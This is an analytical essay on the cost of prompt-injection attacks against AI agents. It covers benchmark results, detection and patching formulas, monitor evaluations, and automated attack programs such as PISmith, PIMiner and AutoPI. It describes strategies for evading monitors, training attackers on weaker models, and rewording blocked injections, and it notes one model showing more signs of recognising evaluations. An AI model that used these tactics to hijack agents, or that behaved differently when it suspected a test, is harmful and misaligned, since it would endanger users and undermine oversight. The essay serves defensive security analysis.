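Anthropic's lead here is large, even though its models ran without their injection-specific safeguards and the other companies' public versions may have had some. But these attacks are static, and Fable 5.1's score is based on only five successes in about 7,100 runs. Scores can also change when Gray Swan updates the collection. The Decoder earlier reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The new version, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, gives 4.8%, although that figure also includes the switches to older models.

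Most of Fable 5.1's failures on the benchmark were in computer use, where known attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and none with other tools. Coding is more vulnerable than computer use, however, to an attacker trained for the purpose.

Google has made progress on security, but its own assessment gives only a limited picture. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family so far. Researchers already generally agreed that training alone could not fully remove vulnerability to prompt injection, so Google aimed to make attacks as difficult as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then came last in Gray Swan's competition. Google's claim may still have been true, since it compared Gemini 2.5 only with Google's earlier models.

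When Gray Swan reran its successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly overstates the newer model's improvement, because participants had developed some of those attacks against the older one. Gemini 4 Argon, available to developers since October 2026, adds real-time screening, according to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*.

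OpenAI has published less about how its models do on each surface. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and tested them only with known attacks. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says in the overview of its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it adjusted both models' refusals after jailbreak resistance got worse. That doesn't show that injections became easier, since OpenAI tests them separately from jailbreaks.

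According to the same overview, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful when it detects signs of a test, any measurement of its safety could be inflated, and an attacker whose email looks ordinary may succeed more often than the published rate suggests.

### Text that users paste in themselves

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the newer model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the card. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. A test of web pages or tools would miss this weakness. Anthropic now covers pasted text in *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, its guide for developers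 moving from Opus 5.

Pasted text is hard to defend against because it arrives in the user's own message, which the model has learned to obey. When someone copies a recruiter's email or an error report into a chat, any instructions an attacker put in it become part of that message. But the attacker has to get each victim to copy the text, which usually takes more work than emailing an agent that reads the inbox by itself. This weakness therefore helps targeted attackers more than mass ones, unless the text is somewhere many people copy from, such as a popular page of code examples.

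## What do monitoring and rapid patching add?

Most of the tests described so far let attackers fail hundreds of times without consequences. On a real service, a monitor may block some of those attempts, and every attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker.

A monitor that blocks injections lowers p. If it stops nine in ten of the injections that would otherwise work, the example email campaign needs about ten times as many emails to break even.

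Exposure raises F because attackers have to practise, and the provider may notice them doing it. Successful searches against SecPO took 227 attempts on average. If a provider noticed 1% of such attempts and closed the account each time, only about one attacker in ten would complete 227 attempts on a single account. The provider would also have a copy of the unfinished injection. David C advises developers to log enough to spot such activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine, avoids this exposure.

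Monitoring can also shorten how long a finished injection keeps working, which limits N. This matters most for mass attacks, because their profits depend on using one injection many times.

### How many victims before someone notices?

Suppose each delivery succeeds with probability p, and the developer notices it with probability d whether or not it succeeds. Once the developer notices, it blocks the injection everywhere. The attacker always gets one delivery, gets another with probability 1 − d, a further one with probability (1 − d)², and so on. The expected number of deliveries is therefore

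1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d

A share p of these deliveries succeed, so the expected number of victims is p/d. If p is 1% and d is 0.1%, the attacker gets an average of 1,000 deliveries and 10 victims. Results vary widely by chance, with about one in eleven campaigns ending without a victim and about one in ten producing 24 or more.

In the profit condition, 1/d now takes the place of N, and the attack pays on average only when

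(pV − c)/d > F

The example campaign earns 49.9 cents per email after delivery costs, so 1,000 emails earn $499, about half of the $1,000 discovery cost. The developer could make the campaign unprofitable by noticing one email in 2,000. Training alone would have to reduce the success rate per email to 0.002% to have the same effect.

Monitoring also makes a high discovery cost more useful. Without monitoring, an attacker can make up for a tenfold increase in F by sending ten times as many emails. But if F is $10,000, the attacker needs to send 20,000 emails to break even, and the developer has to notice only one of them to keep the attacker from doing so.

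The result depends on how the developer learns of the attack. Suppose it learns only from victims, each of whom reports the attack with probability r. Then d equals pr, and the expected number of victims is p/(pr), or 1/r. If one victim in 20 reports the attack, there will be 20 victims on average, however hard the model is to fool. A lower p would only spread them over more emails. Many victims may not notice the attack, since over half of the successful DTaP attacks on SecPO left the user's own task completed. Developers therefore need monitors that also detect failed attempts.

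### When the speed of the fix matters more

So far, the block has taken effect at once. If a fix takes T hours and the attacker makes λ deliveries an hour in the meantime, the expected number of victims becomes

p(1/d + λT)

The table applies this to three campaigns with a p of 1%. In the baseline case, the developer notices 0.1% of deliveries and takes 24 hours to fix the problem.

| Deliveries per hour | Victims at the starting point | If the developer notices ten times as often | If the fix takes one hour |
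|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 241 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 24,010 | 24,001 | 1,010 |

Patching speed matters more than the detection rate when λT is greater than 1/d, that is, when more deliveries happen during the repair than before anyone notices the attack. This is normal for a mass attack. Better detection helps more against a slow campaign. If the attacker has only one target, a fix may come too late to help anyone.

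An attacker can send a million emails in a burst, but each does nothing until an agent opens it. The attack therefore proceeds only as fast as agents read the emails, and a fix released after they are sent still protects users whose agents haven't opened theirs.

Phishing gives an idea of how little time defenders have. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study, found that the average phishing campaign lasts 21 hours from its start to its last victim. MalwareTips quotes the researchers as saying that detection came an average of nine hours after the first victim's visit, and that browser warnings peaked seven hours later. Most of the average campaign was over by then.

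Ordinary software patches take far longer than that. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on software vulnerabilities, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's median for outside reports was 36 to 45 days in 2026, or 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. These delays are tolerable partly because the finder usually keeps the flaw secret until the fix is ready, but a developer responding to an injection already in use has no such period of secrecy.

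### How OpenAI and Google respond to new attacks

OpenAI tries to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent before anyone uses them. It uses an attacking program that has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning after each simulated attempt. When the program discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed, and sends the updated model to users. All Atlas users had received a model trained this way by December 2025. OpenAI also uses records of the attacks to improve the monitors, the agent's safety instructions and the restrictions around it. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it imitates the technique and puts it through the same process.

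If OpenAI patches against an attack before any outsider finds it, the attack has no victims, which is better than any detection rate can achieve. OpenAI reports that its attack-finding program found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. But it hasn't published how often the program finds an attack before outsiders do, or how long a fix takes.

Google's process for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace products is similar but relies on more sources. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists human testers, automated attacks, outside researchers whom Google pays for their findings, and attacks that others have made public. Google's staff reproduce each new attack, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it. A program then generates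 variants. Google uses some to retrain its classifiers and holds others back for testing. It runs simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail with and without each improvement, but Gavish gives no results.

Google can respond to an attack before retraining the model, either by changing settings that control which links Gemini shows or which tools it may use in sequence, or by blocking text that matches a pattern. Gavish describes these "point fixes" as faster than updating a model.

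A fast fix may also be easy to get around because, as David C warns, attackers can reword a blocked phrase. The attacker then pays only for a replacement, which may cost far less than discovering the original injection. In the example campaign, each new version earns $499 on average before the developer notices it, so an attacker who can produce new versions for $20 each will keep going. Fixes for individual injections therefore work best to limit the damage while the developer trains the model to resist the whole technique.

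Companies patch at different speeds, and some don't patch at all. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX described an attack that made AI browsers leak credentials. LayerX had told the makers of six products about it between October 2025 and January 2026. Wen Shao (文少, 2026) reported in the Chinese trade outlet CBI News that OpenAI had patched Atlas, Perplexity had closed the report without acting on it, and Anthropic had tried a fix that LayerX found ineffective. An attacker could have kept using the same idea against the unpatched products.

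### What monitors catch in tests

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of monitors against people who knew about them. In this contest, 839 participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message that its user hadn't requested. They knew which defence they faced and learned whether it had flagged their email, but couldn't see the assistant's reply. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded.

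The contest compared three kinds of monitor. A text classifier from Microsoft checked only the wording of the emails. TaskTracker compared the model's internal activity before and after it read the emails, for signs that its task had changed. The third monitor was an LLM judge, a language model instructed to flag injections. The organisers later tested all the monitors on 25,323 emails that had made the assistant try to send a message.

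| Monitor | Mean attempts before a team's first success | Attacks flagged in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 76% to 95%, depending on the version |
| LLM judge | 506 | 99.4% |

Attackers needed almost six times as many attempts to beat the LLM judge as to beat the text classifier. But at the 15 cents per attempt estimated for SecPO, 506 attempts would cost only about $76. The true cost would be higher because these averages leave out teams that never succeeded.

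Disguising an injection to get past a monitor may also make it less effective. The assistant tried to send a message in 19% of cases where a monitor flagged the email and 4% of cases where none did. Some of the difference probably comes from harmless emails that participants sent to see how the monitors behaved. To the extent that disguises do weaken injections, p and d rise and fall together, and a sensible attacker maximizes p/d. A disguise that cuts p to a fifth of its value and d to a tenth doubles the expected number of victims.

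A monitor's average detection rate can therefore be a poor guide to d. Attackers who can test against a monitor will send only injections that it misses, and d for those injections is close to zero. A monitor that silently logs suspected injections is harder to practise against than one that visibly blocks an email, but it leaves the user unprotected in the meantime. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini shows users a notification when its defences stop an injection. An attacker practising in their own account would presumably see it too.

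After the first phase, the organisers of LLMail-Inject patched their defences, as a developer would. One patch was a blocklist of known attacks and close paraphrases of them. For each sentence in a successful attack, a model wrote paraphrases, and a program measured how far these lay from the original in a numerical representation of meaning. The program then blocked any new sentence within that distance of the original. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only paraphrases produced by the same model, not sentences an attacker rewords some other way.

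In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models. Abdelnabi and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they can't say how much the list contributed. They also found the second-phase attacks were harder for some monitors to catch. The original text classifier flagged 42.5% of them, down from 60.4%.

A more recent study, *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), shows how many weaknesses remain when a developer adds a published defence to a newer model. It describes a program from Google and Michigan State University that looks for as many different vulnerabilities as it can. The program maps the routes by which outside text could influence an agent's actions, tests some of them and uses the results to choose what to test next. It counts a vulnerability as new only if it involves a new combination of harmful outcome,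 injection method and place where the text appears.

ASPIRE found 96 vulnerabilities in an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers then added three defences, one at a time, all of which Nasr and colleagues had already broken.

| Added defence | Vulnerabilities found | Reduction | Attack success rate per test (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | – | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 89 | 7.3% | 45.9% |
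| PIGuard | 84 | 12.5% | 42.0% |
| MELON | 78 | 18.8% | 51.0% |

The smallest reduction may be partly due to chance, since the results of this kind of search vary from run to run. Each vulnerability cost between $0.23 and $2.00 to find, depending on the attacking model and the benchmark.

Those prices don't apply to an outside attacker, because ASPIRE also writes the user's request. It can choose a request that sends the agent straight to the planted text and gives it a reason to act. Existing attack programs that had to work with fixed requests succeeded against the same agent in at most 0.7% of tests. The results should still concern developers who rely on patching, because users make all sorts of requests, and fixing one vulnerability leaves dozens of others that the added defence doesn't cover either.

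### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can catch nearly every attack and still raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their LLM judge on 1,000 real business emails from the former energy company Enron, and it wrongly flagged 5% of them. Real emails often contain instructions, such as requests to forward a report.

Suppose agents read a million emails, ten of which contain injections. At its measured rates, the LLM judge would flag all ten injections and about 50,000 ordinary emails, so only one alarm in 5,000 would be real. Spending a minute on each alarm would take more than 800 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to be 5,000 times lower, about 0.001%, for even half of the alarms to be real.

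Such a monitor could still help expose an attack. If staff checked a random 1% of the alarms, or about 500 emails, d would be about 1% for any injection that the judge flags. By the earlier formula, they would notice a mass campaign after about 100 deliveries. But they would never see an injection that the attacker had refined until the judge missed it.

False alarms do more harm when the monitor blocks what it flags. *RAISED* (2026) describes a common set-up with Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2, in which the software replaces a tool's entire output with a notice that the data was omitted. The agent would lose a whole web page because of one suspicious sentence. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an agent that read 50 emails would have a 92% chance of losing at least one.

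Whether to block depends on what each mistake costs. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, derive a simple rule for this. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is malicious, C_sec the cost of a hijack and C_fid the cost of dropping a legitimate passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec, while dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Dropping it is better when

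α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If a hijack costs $1,000 and a lost email costs $1, the threshold for blocking is about 0.1%. In the million-email example, α is only about 0.02% even after the judge raises an alarm, so blocking would save at most $10,000 in hijacks and cost $50,000 in lost emails. Blocking would be worthwhile only if a hijack cost more than about $5,000, as it might for an agent that can make large payments.

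### When a defence loses legitimate content

Even without a monitor, a model can also drop useful text. Training it to ignore instructions in outside text may teach it to ignore the text itself. An ordinary attack success rate doesn't measure this, because a model that skips a planted sentence scores as well as one that handles it correctly.

Hermon and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, built a benchmark that separates the two. In one task, the model has to list every university mentioned in a document that contains a planted question asking which state Stanford University is in. A hijacked model answers "California". A model that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to its list, and one that ignores the question leaves Stanford out. "Security" is the share of cases in which the model does not obey the planted text, and "fidelity" is the share in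 which the model does not ignore that text.

None of the 48 configurations tested scored highly on both fidelity and security. The undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 96.5% on fidelity but only 47.8% on security. SecAlign training raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

The researchers found a similar problem in 252 scenarios where agents used tools.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
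|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 53.2% |
| Llama 70B, undefended | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama 70B with SecAlign | 98.0% | 31.7% |

The defence didn't cause all of the lost content, since the undefended Llama agent already ignored more than half of the planted text. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these security scores suggest. Users won't always mind when an agent skips a suspicious sentence, but they would if it were translating a contract.

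Better training can recover much of the loss. In the University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), Hermon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model to prefer handling planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. In document editing, which they had left out of the training, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%. They tested only one small model, but the result suggests that developers don't have to accept the whole loss.

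### Do several layers multiply the difficulty?

Developers often reply that no single defence has to be perfect, because an attacker must get past all of them. Google argues that its layered defences force attackers to use methods that are "more easily identified or demand greater resources". In a favourable case, where two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss only 1%.

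LLMail-Inject shows how far real monitors fall short of this. The table compares the share of attacks each combination would have missed if failures were independent with the share it actually missed. The two versions of TaskTracker examined the internal activity of the models Phi-3 and Phi-4.

| Monitors combined | Expected misses if independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
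| TaskTracker (Phi-3) and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and both TaskTrackers | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All of these and the LLM judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The text classifier and the Phi-3 TaskTracker missed attacks almost independently of each other, probably because one examines wording and the other examines a model's internal activity. The two TaskTrackers use the same method with different models, and they often missed the same attacks. The full set of detectors missed about 30 times as many attacks as independence would predict, but only a third as many as the LLM judge missed alone.

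Monitors are likely to miss the same attacks when they look for the same signs, learn from the same examples or use similar models. An attack that reads like an ordinary work email can get past all of them for the same reason. A skilled attacker makes these shared failures more likely by searching for an injection that beats every layer at once. In the contest task that required stealing a figure from another email, where GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, 32% of the teams that tried beat the LLM judge, and 17% beat all the defences together.

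Layers can also interfere with one another, as when a classifier meant to stop hacking passed Fable 5.1's requests to an older model that was easier to hijack. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms. Individually, the monitors in the contest wrongly flagged between 0% and 5.7% of the Enron emails, but the rate rose to 10% when an alarm from any of them was enough to flag an email. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that too high for a deployed product without further tuning.

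## Do automation and reuse make attacks cheap again?

The search attacker that spent an estimated $1,300 per success against SecPO started from scratch in each of its 80 cases. An attacker who reuses what worked in earlier cases can spend much less, and one who downloads someone else's finished program can avoid much of the cost of finding an attack.

### Four ways to automate the search

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University published three automated attackers in 2026, and two researchers at the University of Southern California published a fourth.

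PISmith is a small language model that learns to write injections by trial and error. Training makes the wording of its successful injections more probable. According to *PISmith*, training took 15,000 queries to the target model (100 cases, ten passes, 15 injections per case in each pass). Testing on 1,700 cases, with ten attempts at each, took another 17,000. The attacker succeeded in nearly all of the test cases, but the target was the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

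Three search programs that started from scratch on every case made between 74,000 and 194,000 queries and succeeded in only 11% to 21% of cases on average. PAIR, which made the fewest queries of the three, used about 44 per case, while the trained PISmith used ten. After about 440 cases, PISmith has therefore used fewer queries than PAIR even with its training included, and it also succeeds more often.

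PIMiner has Claude Opus 4.7 attack 160 practice cases through the coding assistant Claude Code, with up to ten attempts at each, and write down what worked and where. Before each new attack, the program picks up to three relevant strategies from these notes. It doesn't train any model. *Agent Against Agent* estimates that, besides the $20 in API fees mentioned earlier, the attacking side cost roughly $127, which a Claude Code subscription covered.

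In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with PISmith's method against a series of increasingly robust commercial models, but they don't report the cost. Damianakis and Psounis timed one stage of such training on their own hardware and estimated that the full training would take about 78 GPU-hours.

Damianakis and Psounis's own program, AutoPI, needs no training. It has a language model write an injection for the case at hand using each of 132 methods in a catalogue, and revises the ones that fail.

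| Attacker | Cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 32,000 queries, 15,000 of them for training | The price of each query and the computation for training |
| PIMiner | About $20 in API fees to build the library | A coding-assistant subscription |
| *Climbing the Hill* | An estimated 78 GPU-hours of training | Fees for querying commercial models |
| AutoPI | 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, no training | Fees when the target is a commercial model |

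At $3 per GPU-hour, 78 GPU-hours cost $234. The fees left out of that figure could easily be larger. If each training stage used ten passes and 15 injections for each of its 180 cases, as PISmith's would, the stage would take 27,000 agent runs, which would cost $2,700 at 10 cents a run. Yin and colleagues could not afford a stage against GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs considerably more to query than its sister models. But a few thousand dollars would hardly deter a criminal group that expects thousands of victims.

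An attacker may not need specialised software. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes how ordinary coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions, wrote attacks in plain language, and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. This method requires the defence's code, which a company can keep private.

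### Learning to attack a model that never fails

Trial and error works only if some trials succeed. PISmith compares the 15 injections it writes for a case, and the comparison teaches it nothing if they all fail or all succeed. If each injection succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K injections includes both outcomes is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With K = 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 25% when the success rate per attempt, s, is 1.9%, but only 0.15% when s is 0.01%. When Yin and colleagues trained PISmith directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, the resulting attackers never succeeded.

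They got around this by training the attacker against weaker models first. An attacker trained against GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After further training against Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts on Terra, which was enough for training against Terra to work. On the 560 cases of AgentDyn, the final attacker succeeded in 69.6% of attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 93.8% of the cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

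The practice target mattered a great deal. An attacker that started on the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 1.4% of cases against Luna, even after training against Luna. In an example that Yin and colleagues examine, training on GPT-4o-mini had taught the attacker to order the agent to abandon the user's task, a tactic that stronger models resist. The successful attackers presented the malicious action as a step in that task, as did many of the injections that got past SecPO.

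In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, indirect injections had succeeded against Luna and Terra only about 3% of the time. Those tests used different scenarios, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show again that a low average success rate is a poor predictor of how well a new attacker will do, even one with only 4 billion parameters.

A developer that sells cheaper, weaker models alongside its best one also gives attackers something to practise on. In this case, the attacker succeeded in only 2.9% of attempts against the best model, Sol, on which it had not trained. Yin and colleagues point out that this is still higher than its success rate against Terra when training against that model began.

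### The same attackers against a tougher model

Damianakis and Psounis compared the attackers on AgentDojo. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, they gave each attacker the same amount of computation, including training. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, they used 97 cases and 50 to 601 attempts per case, depending on the attacker.

| Attacker | GPU-seconds per attempt, including training | Cases broken, Qwen3.6-35B | Cases broken, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
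|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed injection | – | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, working through its catalogue | 0.6 | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | 14.5 | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 0.6 | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | at least 4.7 | 84.1% | 5.2% |

The catalogue run against Qwen took about 96 GPU-hours and broke about 400 cases. That is 14 minutes of GPU time per success, or about 70 cents at $3 an hour.

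Against Haiku, the same program broke six cases in 44,500 attempts. The fixed injection had already broken four with one try per case, so the program averaged more than 22,000 attempts for each additional success. That would cost over $200 even if each run of Haiku as an agent cost only a cent. Automation made attacks on the weaker model very cheap but hardly helped against Haiku, the stronger one.

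Haiku's result may not last, because none of these attackers had trained against it, and training can turn occasional successes into regular ones. When Yin and colleagues gave their attacker extra training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the share of cases it broke within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%.

### What carries over to a new target

Before that extra training, Yin and colleagues tested the Terra-trained attacker on Muse Spark and other models it had not attacked in training. An untrained copy of the same attacking model succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases against any of the first six models in the table.

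| Target | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD training | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |

The attacker writes new injections for every case, so the ability to write them is what transfers here. Finished injections can transfer much less well, as the replayed messages in *Adaptive Adversaries* did.

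In Gray Swan's competition, attacks on the robust Opus 4.5 often worked on weaker models, but not the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues felt able to publish 95 successful attacks on Qwen because none of them worked on any closed model. They also warn that attacks may look more transferable than they are, because participants could adapt a trick from one model to another during the competition.

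Written strategies also transfer. With PIMiner's library, Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. But PIMiner itself succeeded in only one of 21 cases in one test of Opus 4.5 and one of 30 in another.

Attacks developed for one kind of task vary in how well they work on others. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker only on tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub. Against GPT-6 Luna, it broke 80% of GitHub cases within ten attempts but only 15% of shopping cases. In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, the fixed injection, written for AgentDojo, broke none of the 41 scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. PISmith transferred better, going from 100 question-answering cases to 12 other benchmarks with little loss of effectiveness. But its developers gave it a general pretext in advance, so it didn't have to discover one that suited every task.

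An attacker doesn't necessarily have to start again after a model update. The attacker trained on Muse Spark 1.2 still broke 73.9% of cases on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injection, though its success rate per attempt fell from 61.9% to 45.4%. Fixed attack text may lose its effectiveness faster. Gray Swan's collected attacks worked far less often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these are different models with different defences.

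There is much less evidence on whether attacks that work on a rehearsal copy also work on a live agent. GPT-Red's success against the vending machine is a single case. *Agent Against Agent* argues that attackers can build realistic copies because many coding agents are open source, but its experiments use benchmarks rather than live products. A copy usually lacks the victim's files and settings and any monitors on the provider's servers, so success rates measured on copies are probably too high.

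### Spreading the cost over many victims

A mass attack can be profitable even when an injection transfers poorly. Suppose an attacker spends $150 on a PIMiner-style library and finds an injection for the earlier email campaign, where each email costs a tenth of a cent and each success brings in $50. Suppose also that the recipients' agents differ so much from the attacker's copy that only 0.12% of emails succeed instead of 1%. By the profit condition, the campaign breaks even after about 2,500 emails.

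If an attacker sent a million emails, each success would cost about 96 cents, with 13 cents going to discovery and 83 cents to delivery. At a 1% success rate, each success would cost about 12 cents, so the differences between users' models and settings make success about eight times as expensive. Discovery adds little to the cost of each success because it is spread over so many emails.

An injection sent unchanged a million times is easy to block once somebody notices it. Attackers can automatically vary the text, as spammers did to get past filters. At $3 per GPU-hour, one AutoPI attempt costs about 0.05 cents, including the trial run of the agent. Writing a new version for every email would raise the cost per email from 0.1 to at most 0.15 cents. The campaign would then break even at a success rate of 0.003% instead of 0.002%, and a list of known injections would do little to stop it.

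A lack of information is probably the attacker's biggest handicap. All four programs have the user's request when they write an injection and get feedback on whether each practice attempt succeeded. Someone who emails a million strangers usually has neither, which is why Damianakis and Psounis call their own assumptions deliberately permissive.

Training an attacker in advance partly makes up for missing feedback. Yin and colleagues' attacker and PIMiner both did most of their learning before attempting a given case. On the first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B, they broke 42.6% and 31.9% of cases respectively, compared with 10.4% for the fixed injection.

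Reusing someone else's attack program also reduces the risk of detection. At the 1% detection rate assumed earlier, someone training a program with 15,000 queries would lose about 150 accounts. Someone who downloaded the trained program and made ten attempts would have about a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Yin and colleagues have released their trained attack program, so the next user pays nothing for its training.

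### What defenders gain from the same tools

Developers can also use all of these programs. Unlike real attackers, they don't have to hide their practice attacks or replace banned accounts, and they can test the exact model, monitors and settings they are about to release. They can also draw on the model's private reasoning and fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, as OpenAI did with Atlas. None of the four attackers used the target's weights or private reasoning.

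The developer's task is larger, though, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Like RL-Hammer, Yin and colleagues' attacker tends to produce similar injections. Over 99% of its successful injections included some claim of authority, and together they covered 21 of the 34 broader techniques in AutoPI's catalogue. When AutoPI tried the whole catalogue, it broke about half as many cases but found working examples of 31 techniques. That makes it a less effective attacker but may make it a more useful source of training data, although Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on its injections to test this.

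Even a strong general search can miss a model's weakness to a single technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. If Google had run only the general search, it would have overestimated how well the model resists an attacker who specialises.

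Developers also see only some of the attacks that others have found. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gives the full collection to government institutes in the UK and the US. A company doesn't automatically receive the attacks on a competitor's model, even though attacks that broke Opus 4.5 often worked on other models.

Automation helps defenders most when a company runs a robust model on its own servers, watches for practice attempts and updates quickly. An attacker then gets few early successes to learn from and risks losing accounts. Automation helps attackers most when a product uses an open-weight model, because they can download the model and practise as often as they like without the provider noticing. The product's developer may also lack the money or expertise to retrain the model. The cheaper commercial models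 that many companies choose for everyday agents fall between these extremes. Their providers can monitor and update them, but Luna's 93.8% suggests that a small, well-trained attacker can still break them within ten attempts.

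## Is there a ceiling on how expensive attacks can be made?

Cryptography is the standard example of making attacks too expensive to attempt. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message without the key, and who knows no shortcut, has to try one key after another. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. With a 128-bit key, a billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need more than five trillion years on average to find the right one. Moving from 128 to 256 bits in AES, a widely used cipher, multiplies the work of guessing by 2¹²⁸ but adds only about 40% to the work of encrypting.

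No defence against prompt injection has shown anything like this gap. Doubling the attacker's cost per success is equivalent to adding one bit to a key. On the earlier estimate, attacks on SecPO cost 75 times as much as attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a difference of about six bits. OpenAI's reported failure rate for indirect injections fell by about a quarter between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, equivalent to less than half a bit.

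Nobody has proved that the AES cipher has no shortcut. People trust it because decades of attempts to find one have failed. Guessing a key is slow because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. A guess with one wrong bit fails as completely as a guess with a hundred. If attackers could check each bit of a 128-bit key separately, they would need at most 128 guesses. Prompt injection lies between these extremes. An agent that mentions the planted text, or carries out half of it, gives the attacker a hint that search programs can use to improve the injection.

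### A short prompt can still be hard to find

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt will still bring it out. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, whose weight, α, is tiny in a well-trained model.

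The attacker's prompt consists of sentences that the badly behaved component would be likely to write. Each sentence is evidence about which component is at work, and on average it multiplies the odds of the bad one by about e^β, where β measures how easy the two are to tell apart. After n sentences, odds that started near α have grown to about αe^(βn). To bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker needs a prompt of at most

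(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, using natural logarithms. If the developer makes the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the sum in brackets grows by only 13.8. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, so the attacker would need one to three more sentences. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they predicted that about three sentences would be enough to make an agreeable model disagreeable, and an experiment roughly confirmed this.

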